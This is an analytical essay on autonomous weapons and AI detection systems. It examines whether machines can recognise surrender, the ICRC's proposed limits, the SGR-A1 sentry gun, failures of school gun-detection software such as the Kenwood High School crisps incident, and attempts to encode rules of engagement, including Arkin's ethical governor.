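Anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected from attack, as long as they stop fighting and don't try to escape. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that machines can tell military objects from civilian ones, at least in some settings, and asks whether they could also notice that a lawful target has just surrendered.

The first difficulty he raises is perception. To identify an enemy soldier, the software only needs to recognise a person and perhaps a uniform. To recognise a surrender, it must also detect that the soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, possibly through smoke or in poor light.

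The signals for surrender depend on context. A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs onto the vehicle or stands beside it. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew gathers on deck. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn signals like these. Surrendering infantry in a city or a jungle are much harder to recognise, partly because the two sides may have different ideas of what counts as surrendering. He concludes that a machine would have to recognise that a soldier intends to stop fighting, to show this to the enemy, and to make it so plain that it would be unreasonable to overlook it.

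Wood answers that the law requires soldiers who want to surrender to express that intent clearly, so no one has to read their minds. The recognised gestures also usually leave them unable to fight. This is a good reply for ordinary cases, since software can look for raised, empty hands without inferring what the person is thinking. It is less helpful when the gesture is ambiguous or dishonest.

Feigned surrender is a form of perfidy, the war crime of abusing the law's protection to gain an advantage. Suppose soldiers raise their hands whenever a drone appears and start shooting again when it leaves. They can neutralise the drone indefinitely if it spares everyone who makes the gesture, but if its software starts to ignore the gesture, it will kill people who are really surrendering. Sparrow argues that before attacking a unit that "surrenders" a second time, one would have to be very confident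 that both surrenders were false.

A drone that cannot take prisoners also complicates surrender. If no troops are near enough to collect a soldier who has surrendered to it, Sparrow thinks the soldier is permitted to take up arms again after a reasonable time. That would not be perfidy, but the other side could see it as much the same, and armies might then come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

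Sparrow considers several ways around these problems. A person could approve every attack, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous and would need a working communications link. Designers could restrict the weapon to attacking units that are firing, since these have obviously not surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing while it was nearby. This is lawful and would protect them without their surrendering.

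Forces could also carry radio beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but hardly for every infantryman, and even less so for militia members. Machines would still have to recognise other signals unless armies agreed that only the beacon counted as surrender, and then a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to a machine at all. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender rarely arises, such as attacks on submerged submarines, or where signals of surrender are easy to detect.

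Sparrow considers the time between launch and impact morally important for weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. A long-range torpedo may travel for as long as forty minutes, and the target ship's crew might surrender during that time. He would call their deaths a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship was a lawful target and showed no sign of surrender at launch. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". An unmanned submarine that hunts for any military ship in a wide area is on a "long leash", because nobody has checked whether the ship it eventually finds has surrendered. As the interval grows, the task of noticing surrender falls more to the weapon and less to the person who launched it.

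Even a small risk of attacking soldiers who have surrendered accumulates over repeated attacks. Suppose a drone is sent to attack 20 enemy positions, with a 5% chance at each that the soldiers have surrendered by the time it arrives, and it fails to recognize one surrender in five. The risk of attacking surrendered soldiers is then 1% at each position (0.05 × 0.2). If the cases are independent, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

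Sparrow leaves open whether some long-leash uses are acceptable. He thinks the person who launches the weapon could perhaps accept responsibility for it if the risk is low enough, but he still feels it would be wrong to release a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered. Time is also only an approximate measure of the problem, because what the operator knows about the particular target matters at least as much. A drone that flies for two minutes into a village nobody has observed may be more dangerous to surrendering soldiers than a torpedo that travels for forty minutes towards a ship that the launching crew has been watching. Sparrow partly allows for this by also treating a weapon as being on a long leash when it is free to choose among targets.

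### A human baseline

Sparrow describes three standards that people might demand of a machine that has to tell combatants from civilians and people who surrender. It might have to do this as reliably as soldiers actually do in war, as reliably as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He doesn't choose among them. Even the lowest standard is hard to apply, because it requires knowing how often soldiers make these mistakes.

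The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people can badly misidentify a target even under conditions that look favourable. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the airport. The Americans expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed such a car for about eight hours and saw its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, stop at several places and load containers. They thought he belonged to the Islamic State's Afghan branch and that the containers held explosives. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, and a *New York Times* investigation found that he had been carrying water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

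The American military admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led an investigation and attributed the mistake to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. He reported that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, but thought someone under the pressure of the moment could easily miss this.

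In Winter's terms, the observers had hours of video and mostly recognised what was in it, including a white Corolla, a man and some containers. They misjudged who the man was and what he was doing. Better object recognition might have picked out the child, but it would not have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

The Kabul strike that killed Ahmadi, a civilian, undermines any argument that assumes human observers will reliably recognise civilians, though a single case can't give an error rate. It also casts doubt on the idea that a machine could learn this judgement simply by imitating human decisions, since analysts labelling the video before the strike would have marked Ahmadi as a legitimate target.

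Recognition, one of Winter's three tasks, has clearly advanced since 2020, and developers in Ukraine now offer it even for small attack drones. Some of the perception that Sparrow thought difficult is now routine in good conditions. OpenPose, a program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2017, locates people's joints in video, which is much of what a system needs to detect raised hands. Cheap drones have made observation easier because they can carry a camera close to a person.

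Progress in judging is harder to show. General-purpose models can now describe what people in a photograph seem to be doing, which is closer to judgement than a label such as "rifle". But a plausible description may be wrong, as the Kabul crews' account of Ahmadi's day was. Wood's evidence that a machine can recognise surrender is two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, which reportedly have this function. He cites no test in which a machine told a real surrender from a false one. Lowering the classifier's threshold would not help, because real and false gestures of surrender can look identical.

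### The bus and the command centre

The ICRC holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that users must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before activating an autonomous weapon. It therefore concludes that they may aim one only at kinds of target whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike. The ICRC considers this difficult or impossible to ensure for people, which is one reason it wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

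A person's status can change between a weapon's activation and its impact in ways that no profile captures. The ICRC's supporting point about the "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in armed conflict is less convincing, because tanks can also appear in endlessly many positions and kinds of light, and classifiers cope with much of that variety.

Objects can change status too. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. An operator might see soldiers board the bus and activate a weapon whose profile includes that type of bus. If the soldiers get off and schoolchildren get on before the weapon finds it, the weapon can still recognise the bus correctly, even though it is no longer a military objective.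 A missile, tank, military radar or warship is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. This limit was in the December 2025 rolling text but not in the later draft, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked states to restore it.

The ICRC's rule would reduce the problem of changing status but not remove it. A tank remains a military objective by nature while its crew climbs out to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank may kill the crew. The rule also has a military drawback. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies and assaults because they lack military ones. Under the rule, neither side could use an autonomous weapon against a civilian van full of enemy assault troops, even when attacking the van would be lawful.

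Wood objects more fundamentally to judging a weapon by what it might hit. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. Destroying it is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and pose some risk to people in the office block next door. The alternative is a small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. It would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

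Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm may even require the commander to choose the drone. A critic could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out one by one. Wood replies that the commander is attacking the same building in either case, that the drone makes no decisions of its own, and that the bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner at all.

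The disagreement is about what counts as one attack. Wood treats the whole operation as an attack on the command centre, so the cleaners' deaths count as incidental harm in the proportionality assessment. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. Sparrow similarly suggests that, if an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a platform that launches its own attacks, launching it is most naturally an attack on everything it might strike. On the ICRC's view or Sparrow's, a commander who knows that the drone will shoot several cleaners knowingly launches unlawful attacks on them, even though the bomb would kill more people.

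That result would be worse for the cleaners who would have survived the drone, so Wood has the better argument about reducing harm in this example. But the example assumes that the commander could lawfully destroy a closed building with everyone inside, and that he has a fairly reliable estimate of the drone's mistakes. Suppose he instead sends the same drone to look for fighters in a crowded street. The street is not a military objective and he could not lawfully bomb it, so he can't defend the drone as a less harmful way of doing something he was already allowed to do. Anyone the drone shoots is then the target of the attack, even if that person is a civilian carrying a broom.

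## Sentry guns, police robots and weapon detectors

An army can avoid much of the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians by placing a weapon where civilians don't go. South Korea's SGR-A1, for example, is a fixed sentry gun for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the fortified 250-kilometre strip that has separated the country from North Korea since the 1953 armistice. Police forces and schools can't clear the public out of a street or a playground, so their machines have to work among people who are nearly all harmless.

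### The SGR-A1 step by step

Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, led the team that developed the gun from 2006. It has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, according to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015). Together they can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The gun then alerts a command centre, according to Army Technology, which based its report on a 2010 trial on information from the South Korean news agency Yonhap.

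The gun then gives a spoken warning. In 2007, The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* found no sign that the gun could do this, so Samsung either added the function later or had not advertised it.

A person who comes within ten metres must give an access code, which the gun checks by voice recognition. If the person can't, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun, according to *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a page on a website about the border. A password is a sensible way to recognise South Korean soldiers returning to their post in the dark. But it can't be the test for every shot, because the machine gun has a range of 800 metres and the code is required only within ten.

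The software reportedly recognises that an intruder is surrendering if he drops his weapon and raises his hands, but Velez-Green cites no test of this. With the wide-angle camera from the earlier examples, a person 800 metres away would be about one pixel wide, so the gun would need a zoom lens to detect his hands. The public descriptions also don't explain how the software would classify an unarmed person, who has no weapon to drop.

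If the intruder does not surrender, the sentry gun can fire on him with its Daewoo K3 light machine gun. The version in the 2010 trial also had a 40-millimetre grenade launcher, and an operator could order the sentry gun to fire either weapon.

None of these steps establishes that the person is an enemy soldier. Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy, and Military Periscope's weapons database entry, *SGR-1 sentry robot*, describes the same presumption. The target profile is therefore little more than "person", almost as crude as a landmine's. It is usable only because the army keeps civilians out, so nearly every alarm is correct even with poor software. Velez-Green thinks such a gun would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where the vast majority of people who cross illegally are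 no military threat.

He also writes that there are no civilians in the DMZ, which isn't quite true. A farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies in its southern half, and North Koreans occasionally cross the zone to defect. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier, Oh Chong-song, ran across the line at Panmunjom, where the two sides hold talks, while his comrades shot at him. He collapsed beside a wall on the southern side, too badly wounded to raise his hands or recite a code, and South Korean soldiers crawled out to rescue him. A gun that treated everyone in the zone as hostile would have classified him as an enemy.

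The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the duty to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt. A fence reduces that doubt, but it doesn't establish why someone crossed it. When there is no fighting, decades after the armistice, the stricter policing standard may well apply instead, and it prohibits killing someone merely for trespassing.

### Whether the sentry gun can fire by itself

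Velez-Green trusts reports that the SGR-A1 can select and fire at targets with a person only on the loop. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team and said in 2007 that the final decision about shooting "should be made by a human". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot is able to make that decision itself. The remark is weak evidence, because an engineer explaining a safety rule in the design could have used the same word.

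Samsung has denied that the gun has such a mode. The company told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could keep watch automatically but not fire automatically. The accounts in *The Register* and *Army Technology* also describe people deciding on the response. Velez-Green suspects that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could admit to an autonomous mode after all the bad press about killer robots. His suspicion, if correct, is only a reason to give the denial less weight. He concludes that outsiders cannot be sure.

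If the mode exists, the SGR-A1 is probably an autonomous weapon under the GGE's definition, even if no soldier ever switches it on.

Little is known about the gun's present use. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational in the DMZ, but he did not give their exact number or positions. The website about the border carries a request for readers to write in if they know the gun's current status.

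### How a camera detects a gun

Hundreds of American school buildings are believed to use software that searches surveillance video for guns, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The software is an image classifier connected to ordinary security cameras. It examines people and the objects around them and sends an alert when an object's score as a firearm exceeds a threshold. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, trained its classifier on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Omnilert, a competitor based in Virginia, claims that one standard graphics card can process 55 camera streams at 15 frames a second.

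ZeroEyes and Omnilert both have people check the image before an alert goes out. ZeroEyes (2026) employs former soldiers and police officers as reviewers and claims that police and school officials can receive a verified alert three to five seconds after detection. Omnilert claims that its staff can verify an image in as little as three seconds, and that an automatic response, such as locking doors or dispatching police, can follow two seconds later. A few seconds may be enough to rule out an umbrella, but hardly enough to identify a blurred object in somebody's hand. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet, the human check failed to stop the alert, and the school went into lockdown.

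Camera-based gun detectors can't detect a gun in a bag or under a coat. In FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, a ZeroEyes executive said the weapon must be "brandished". It must also be in view of a camera connected to the software. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. The school was running Omnilert, but he did not show the gun to any camera connected to the software. He fired ten shots within 17 seconds, so police would not have arrived in time even if they had been alerted at the first shot.

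Evidence of benefit is scarce. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. That is some evidence of benefit, but judging the system also requires knowing how many guns it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such software has prevented a shooting.

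### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four teenagers were eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a lift home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert about one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen.

Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. A company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the crisp packet and the way Allen was holding it. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software reacted to the position, angle and movement of his hand. In the image, an unidentified object extended slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. Both explanations may be right, because a classifier can respond to a hand and an object as one pattern.

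Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. They thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district, the company told The Baltimore Banner. The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant then reviewed it and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

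Police came anyway because the alert had also gone to people who were not meant to judge it. Five school employees, including the principal, and ten police officers received it. The principal opened the message on her phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand. The inspector general found that zooming in like this could cause a user to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.

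The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports, citing the students' lawsuit, that at least six patrol cars came. Eight officers ran towards the boys, several with their guns drawn, then made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer thanked them for not running, which he said "would have been a real problem".

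The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. Their lawyer, Lon Engel, said the principal had overridden the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The principal had told the inspector general that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

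Omnilert replied that it designs the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a defensible reason for a low threshold only if false alarms do little harm, which isn't the case if each one can reach fifteen people and any of them can call the police. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, also uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting the parents of pupils with toy weapons, so he may have meant that no false alarm had led to a police response.

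The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The lawsuit presents this as more than 99% false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That is a slight overstatement, since an alert about a school police officer's own pistol correctly identifies a gun but needs no response. Engel puts the number of false positives at twelve a day, which would be about one every nineteen months for each of the 7,000 cameras that the district says it has connected. Because guns in schools are so rare, even that low rate makes most alerts wrong.

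IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the complaint, the software rated its detection of Allen's "gun" at 90% confidence. If other alerts had similar ratings, the chance that police were needed after an alert rated 90% was far below 90%.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, because the software analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, is unconvinced and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias in the principal's decision or in the software. The research on commercial face-analysis programs showed that a classifier can make more errors with dark-skinned people even if it was not designed to use skin colour. Ruling out that kind of bias would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

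On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another false alert led police to search Parkville High School in the same county, according to the AI Incident Database.

### The case against Evolv

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner for entrances that can find weapons a camera can't see. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about the scanner's accuracy. Evolv had advertised that artificial intelligence enabled the scanner to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

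The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife into school, which the scanner reportedly failed to detect, and used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If this means that half of all people without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to detect more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms. The FTC also said in its complaint that the scanners detect only metal, as EFF, a digital-rights organisation, points out.

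These remain allegations, because Evolv settled. The proposed order would ban the company from making unsupported claims about accuracy and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*, and many schools have kept the scanners. The case illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Any gains from the software were evidently too small for the school in the knife case to avoid that trade-off.

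### Armed robots under remote control

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of C-4 to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have put his officers in grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers. Officers had identified Johnson, steered the robot and set off the explosive, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon.

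On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted eight to three to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger. Only a few senior officers could give the order, and only if alternatives had failed or the officers had concluded that alternatives would not work. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to the robots but might equip them with explosives. After a week of protests, the board banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

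The newest products are less dangerous. Mithril Defense, a Texas company, sells schools Campus Guardian Angel, a system that keeps small plastic drones in boxes in the hallways. *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (Campus Security Today, 2026) describes how a member of staff raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, and professional pilots then fly the drones. The pilots work from a command centre in Austin and can use the drones to distract an attacker with high-pitched noise, fire pepper balls at him or ram him at high speed. The company's chief executive says the idea came from conversations with Ukrainian soldiers, according to *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025).

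Florida set aside $557,000 for a trial in three school districts. By July 2026 at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to receive drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company claims that the drones can reach an attacker within 15 seconds. In May, Blad (2026) reported in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that the first school, Deltona High School in Florida, planned to install 39 of them for its 1,700 students. In late August, the trials had still not begun (Blad, 2026). Critics told The Washington Times (2025) that a determined killer can shoot through distractions and that the drones can't get through locked doors, although the company says they can smash windows. So far the evidence comes from demonstrations in which the attacker is a mannequin or an actor who expects the drones.

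Most security robots are unarmed. The Knightscope K5, for example, is a wheeled machine with cameras and other sensors that patrols car parks and shopping centres and sends video to a guard. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and 2024. Such a robot can still invade people's privacy or run into them. A false report can also have serious consequences, as the Kenwood case shows, because the people who respond may be armed.

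### What a machine would have to know about a last resort

If Allen had been holding a real pistol, the alert would have been correct, but it would have contained almost none of the information an officer needs to decide whether killing is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A boy holding a gun at his hip may be showing it to his friends, carrying it out of fear or about to kill someone, and only the last could justify lethal force.

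A machine would also have to judge whether something milder than shooting would work. It would have to estimate whether the man would put the gun down if someone talked to him, whether his friends could get behind a locked door in time, and whether officers are close enough to restrain him. A camera can supply some of the evidence, such as the distance to the door, but the answers depend mostly on the man's state of mind and on what other people are about to do. Human officers also guess at these things, and sometimes guess badly, but they can ask him a question and listen to his answer.

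The SGR-A1 reportedly escalates from a warning to rubber bullets to machine-gun fire when someone fails to give the code. That person may be deaf, injured or too frightened to speak, and silence doesn't make him more dangerous. To follow the policing standard for gradual use of force, the machine would have to establish that he had heard and understood the warning, had had time to comply and was still threatening somebody's life.

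Officers often shoot to defend themselves, but an officer operating a robot remotely has no need to. He can therefore often wait where an officer on the spot would have to fire. This is the strongest argument against what the police did in Dallas. Johnson was cornered, and if nobody had to go near him, the police could perhaps have kept talking or used the robot to deliver gas. But he had said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. Even with hindsight, people who know these facts disagree about whether killing him was unavoidable, so it is unclear what answer engineers could train a machine to give.

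Even a machine allowed to fire only at someone who is shooting at other people might kill the person stopping an attack. This much narrower rule would exclude the boy with the pistol at his hip and most other doubtful cases. But Florida allows trained school employees to carry guns so they can stop an attacker, and one of them could look just like the killer on a drone's camera. Police officers make this mistake too. In Arvada, Colorado, in June 2021, a passer-by named Johnny Hurley shot a gunman who had just murdered a policeman. Hurley was holding the gunman's rifle when another officer arrived, took him for the attacker and killed him.

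## Turning rules of engagement into limits on a machine

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may act, so soldiers rarely have to work out the limits on force from the law itself. Commanders issue these rules before an operation and in fairly definite terms, which makes them an obvious starting point for an engineer who wants to build limits into a weapon.

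### What the rules contain

Governments and senior commanders write rules of engagement with the help of military lawyers. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules for all forces, and commanders add others for each operation. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat, must approve the rules for NATO operations, but members can still forbid their own troops to do some of what the rules allow. Most rules are secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them, but soldiers often carry a short version on a card.

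The law limits what rules of engagement may permit, but within that limit they are largely a matter of policy. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes, including lawful ones, because he feared that civilian deaths would turn Afghans against his troops. The American defence secretary Pete Hegseth has instead expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to reduce civilian harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A government may drop such restrictions, but distinction and proportionality still bind its forces. The same drone could therefore fly under strict rules one year and loose ones the next, so its designers would need to keep the legal minimum separate from the settings a commander can change.

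Some rules of engagement determine who may authorise an attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes American thresholds based on how many civilians planners expect a strike to kill. In Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians reportedly had to go as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval. These thresholds determined only who had to decide, so a strike could be lawful above the threshold or unlawful below it.

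Other rules concern the target. Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight. They may attack anyone else only in response to a *hostile act*, such as an attack on them or on people they are protecting, or *hostile intent*, which is the threat of an imminent attack. They normally also need *positive identification*. The card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined this as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one, and soldiers who lacked that certainty had to ask the next higher commander.

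Air-defence crews often have no time to ask, so a commander gives them one of three settings in advance:

- *Weapons free*: they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold*: they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how they treat unknown aircraft. If an aircraft doesn't answer the coded radio check and nothing else identifies it, crews may shoot it down under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Weapons free is therefore tolerable only where a commander has good reason to believe that no civilian aircraft are flying. The distinction is easy to program, because software that sorts aircraft into friendly, hostile and unknown only needs a switch for whether it may fire at the unknown ones. None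 of the settings helps when the identification itself is wrong, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### Limits that a machine can apply

A rule keeps most of its meaning as a limit on a machine if it refers to something the weapon can measure or count. The weapon can compare its position with a boundary on a map, check a clock before each attack, count its attacks and stop when it receives an abort command. The GGE's texts include similar limits among their measures of human control. Crews have used one such limit for decades by setting the Harpy's search area before launch.

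Limits on area and time reduce wrongful attacks even if the classifier stays the same. A drone that passes 50 civilian vehicles an hour examines 200 in four hours. At the 0.2% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, and if errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%. In a one-hour search, the chance is about 10%. A cap of one attack per flight limits the drone to one mistaken attack, but doesn't make that attack less likely.

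These limits can fail too. An enemy can fake satellite-navigation signals so that the drone miscalculates its position, or jam the radio so that the abort command never arrives. A limit on target type is easy to write down, but it is no more reliable than the classifier that applies it.

American policy already requires some of this. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or seek further input from its operator. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By November, they had found no public evidence of a new version.

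Blycha and colleagues also propose writing a whole mission plan as limits that software can enforce. A planner drafts an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules, each of which states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. Before the drone acts, separate software checks the act against these rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, the software could require approval from several officers. The drone stores the rules on its own hardware, so they still apply if it loses its communications link. Its authority to act ends once it goes beyond the area, period or target types in the plan.

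Their detailed example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The scheme is plausible for geographic boundaries and time limits. They also want to write the "commander's intent" into the rules, which is much more doubtful. Armies explain the purpose of an order so that subordinates can depart from its wording when circumstances change, and a fixed rule can't anticipate every such change.

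### Rules that need judgement

Hostile intent is hard to define for a machine, which has to infer it from behaviour that may be innocent or deliberately misleading. A warship's software could treat a boat as hostile if it approaches at high speed and ignores warnings. This rule would wrongly flag some smugglers and careless fishermen. It would probably also have missed the two men who brought a boat full of explosives alongside USS Cole in Aden harbour in 2000, reportedly waved to the crew, and then blew up the boat, killing 17 sailors.

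Excessive harm is even harder to define for a machine, because the harm must be weighed against military advantage, which sensors can't see. A camera may be able to count people near a bridge, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on whether an enemy brigade needs to cross it tonight, whether there is another crossing, and what the commander plans to do next. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) therefore concludes that people must assess a system's results in light of the current situation and the rules of engagement in force, usually with some form of human control.

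A machine with a working radio link can easily be programmed to refer cases to a commander when a person's status is in doubt, as the soldiers in Iraq had to do. Detecting the doubt is harder to automate, because a classifier can give a high score even when the case is doubtful. A soldier may also become suspicious because of information that isn't in the image, such as a report that a neighbouring unit captured two enemy vehicles that morning.

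### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2006 and 2009, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology led a US Army-funded attempt to put even these difficult rules into software. He called the central part an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor sits between the weapon and the software that plans its actions, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains. When the planning software proposes a lethal action, the governor collects the available evidence in logical form and compares it with constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking religious buildings. Others are obligations, such as an order to destroy enemy vehicles in a certain zone. In simplified notation, where a is the proposed action and s is the situation as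 the system has recorded it, the test is:

permit(a, s) = (no prohibition forbids a in s) AND (at least one obligation requires a in s)

Because of the second condition, the machine holds fire by default. A tank in the zone meets both conditions. The same tank beside a mosque fails because a prohibition applies, and a tank outside the zone fails because nobody has ordered its destruction. If an action passes, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release point that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

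Arkin's group tested a prototype in computer simulations. One scenario was based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in a cemetery and commanders held fire because their rules protected such places. The governor also blocked the simulated attack. In another scenario, it had to choose a weapon and release point for an attack near civilian buildings. The tests showed that the logic worked when the software was given the right facts, but not whether a real drone would have recognised the cemetery or the fighters.

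*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to the whole design because a governor can apply the rules about soldiers and civilians only after something else has told the two apart. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The prototype could look for the least harmful way to attack, but even that may be excessive.

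*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) belongs to a line of research that uses formal verification, which systematically checks a model of a program against a stated property. Such a proof could establish that a drone never fires when it has recorded a hospital within range, but not that it records every hospital. In the formula, s contains only what the system has recorded, so an unlawful attack can still pass the test if one entry is wrong, even when the test itself has no flaws.

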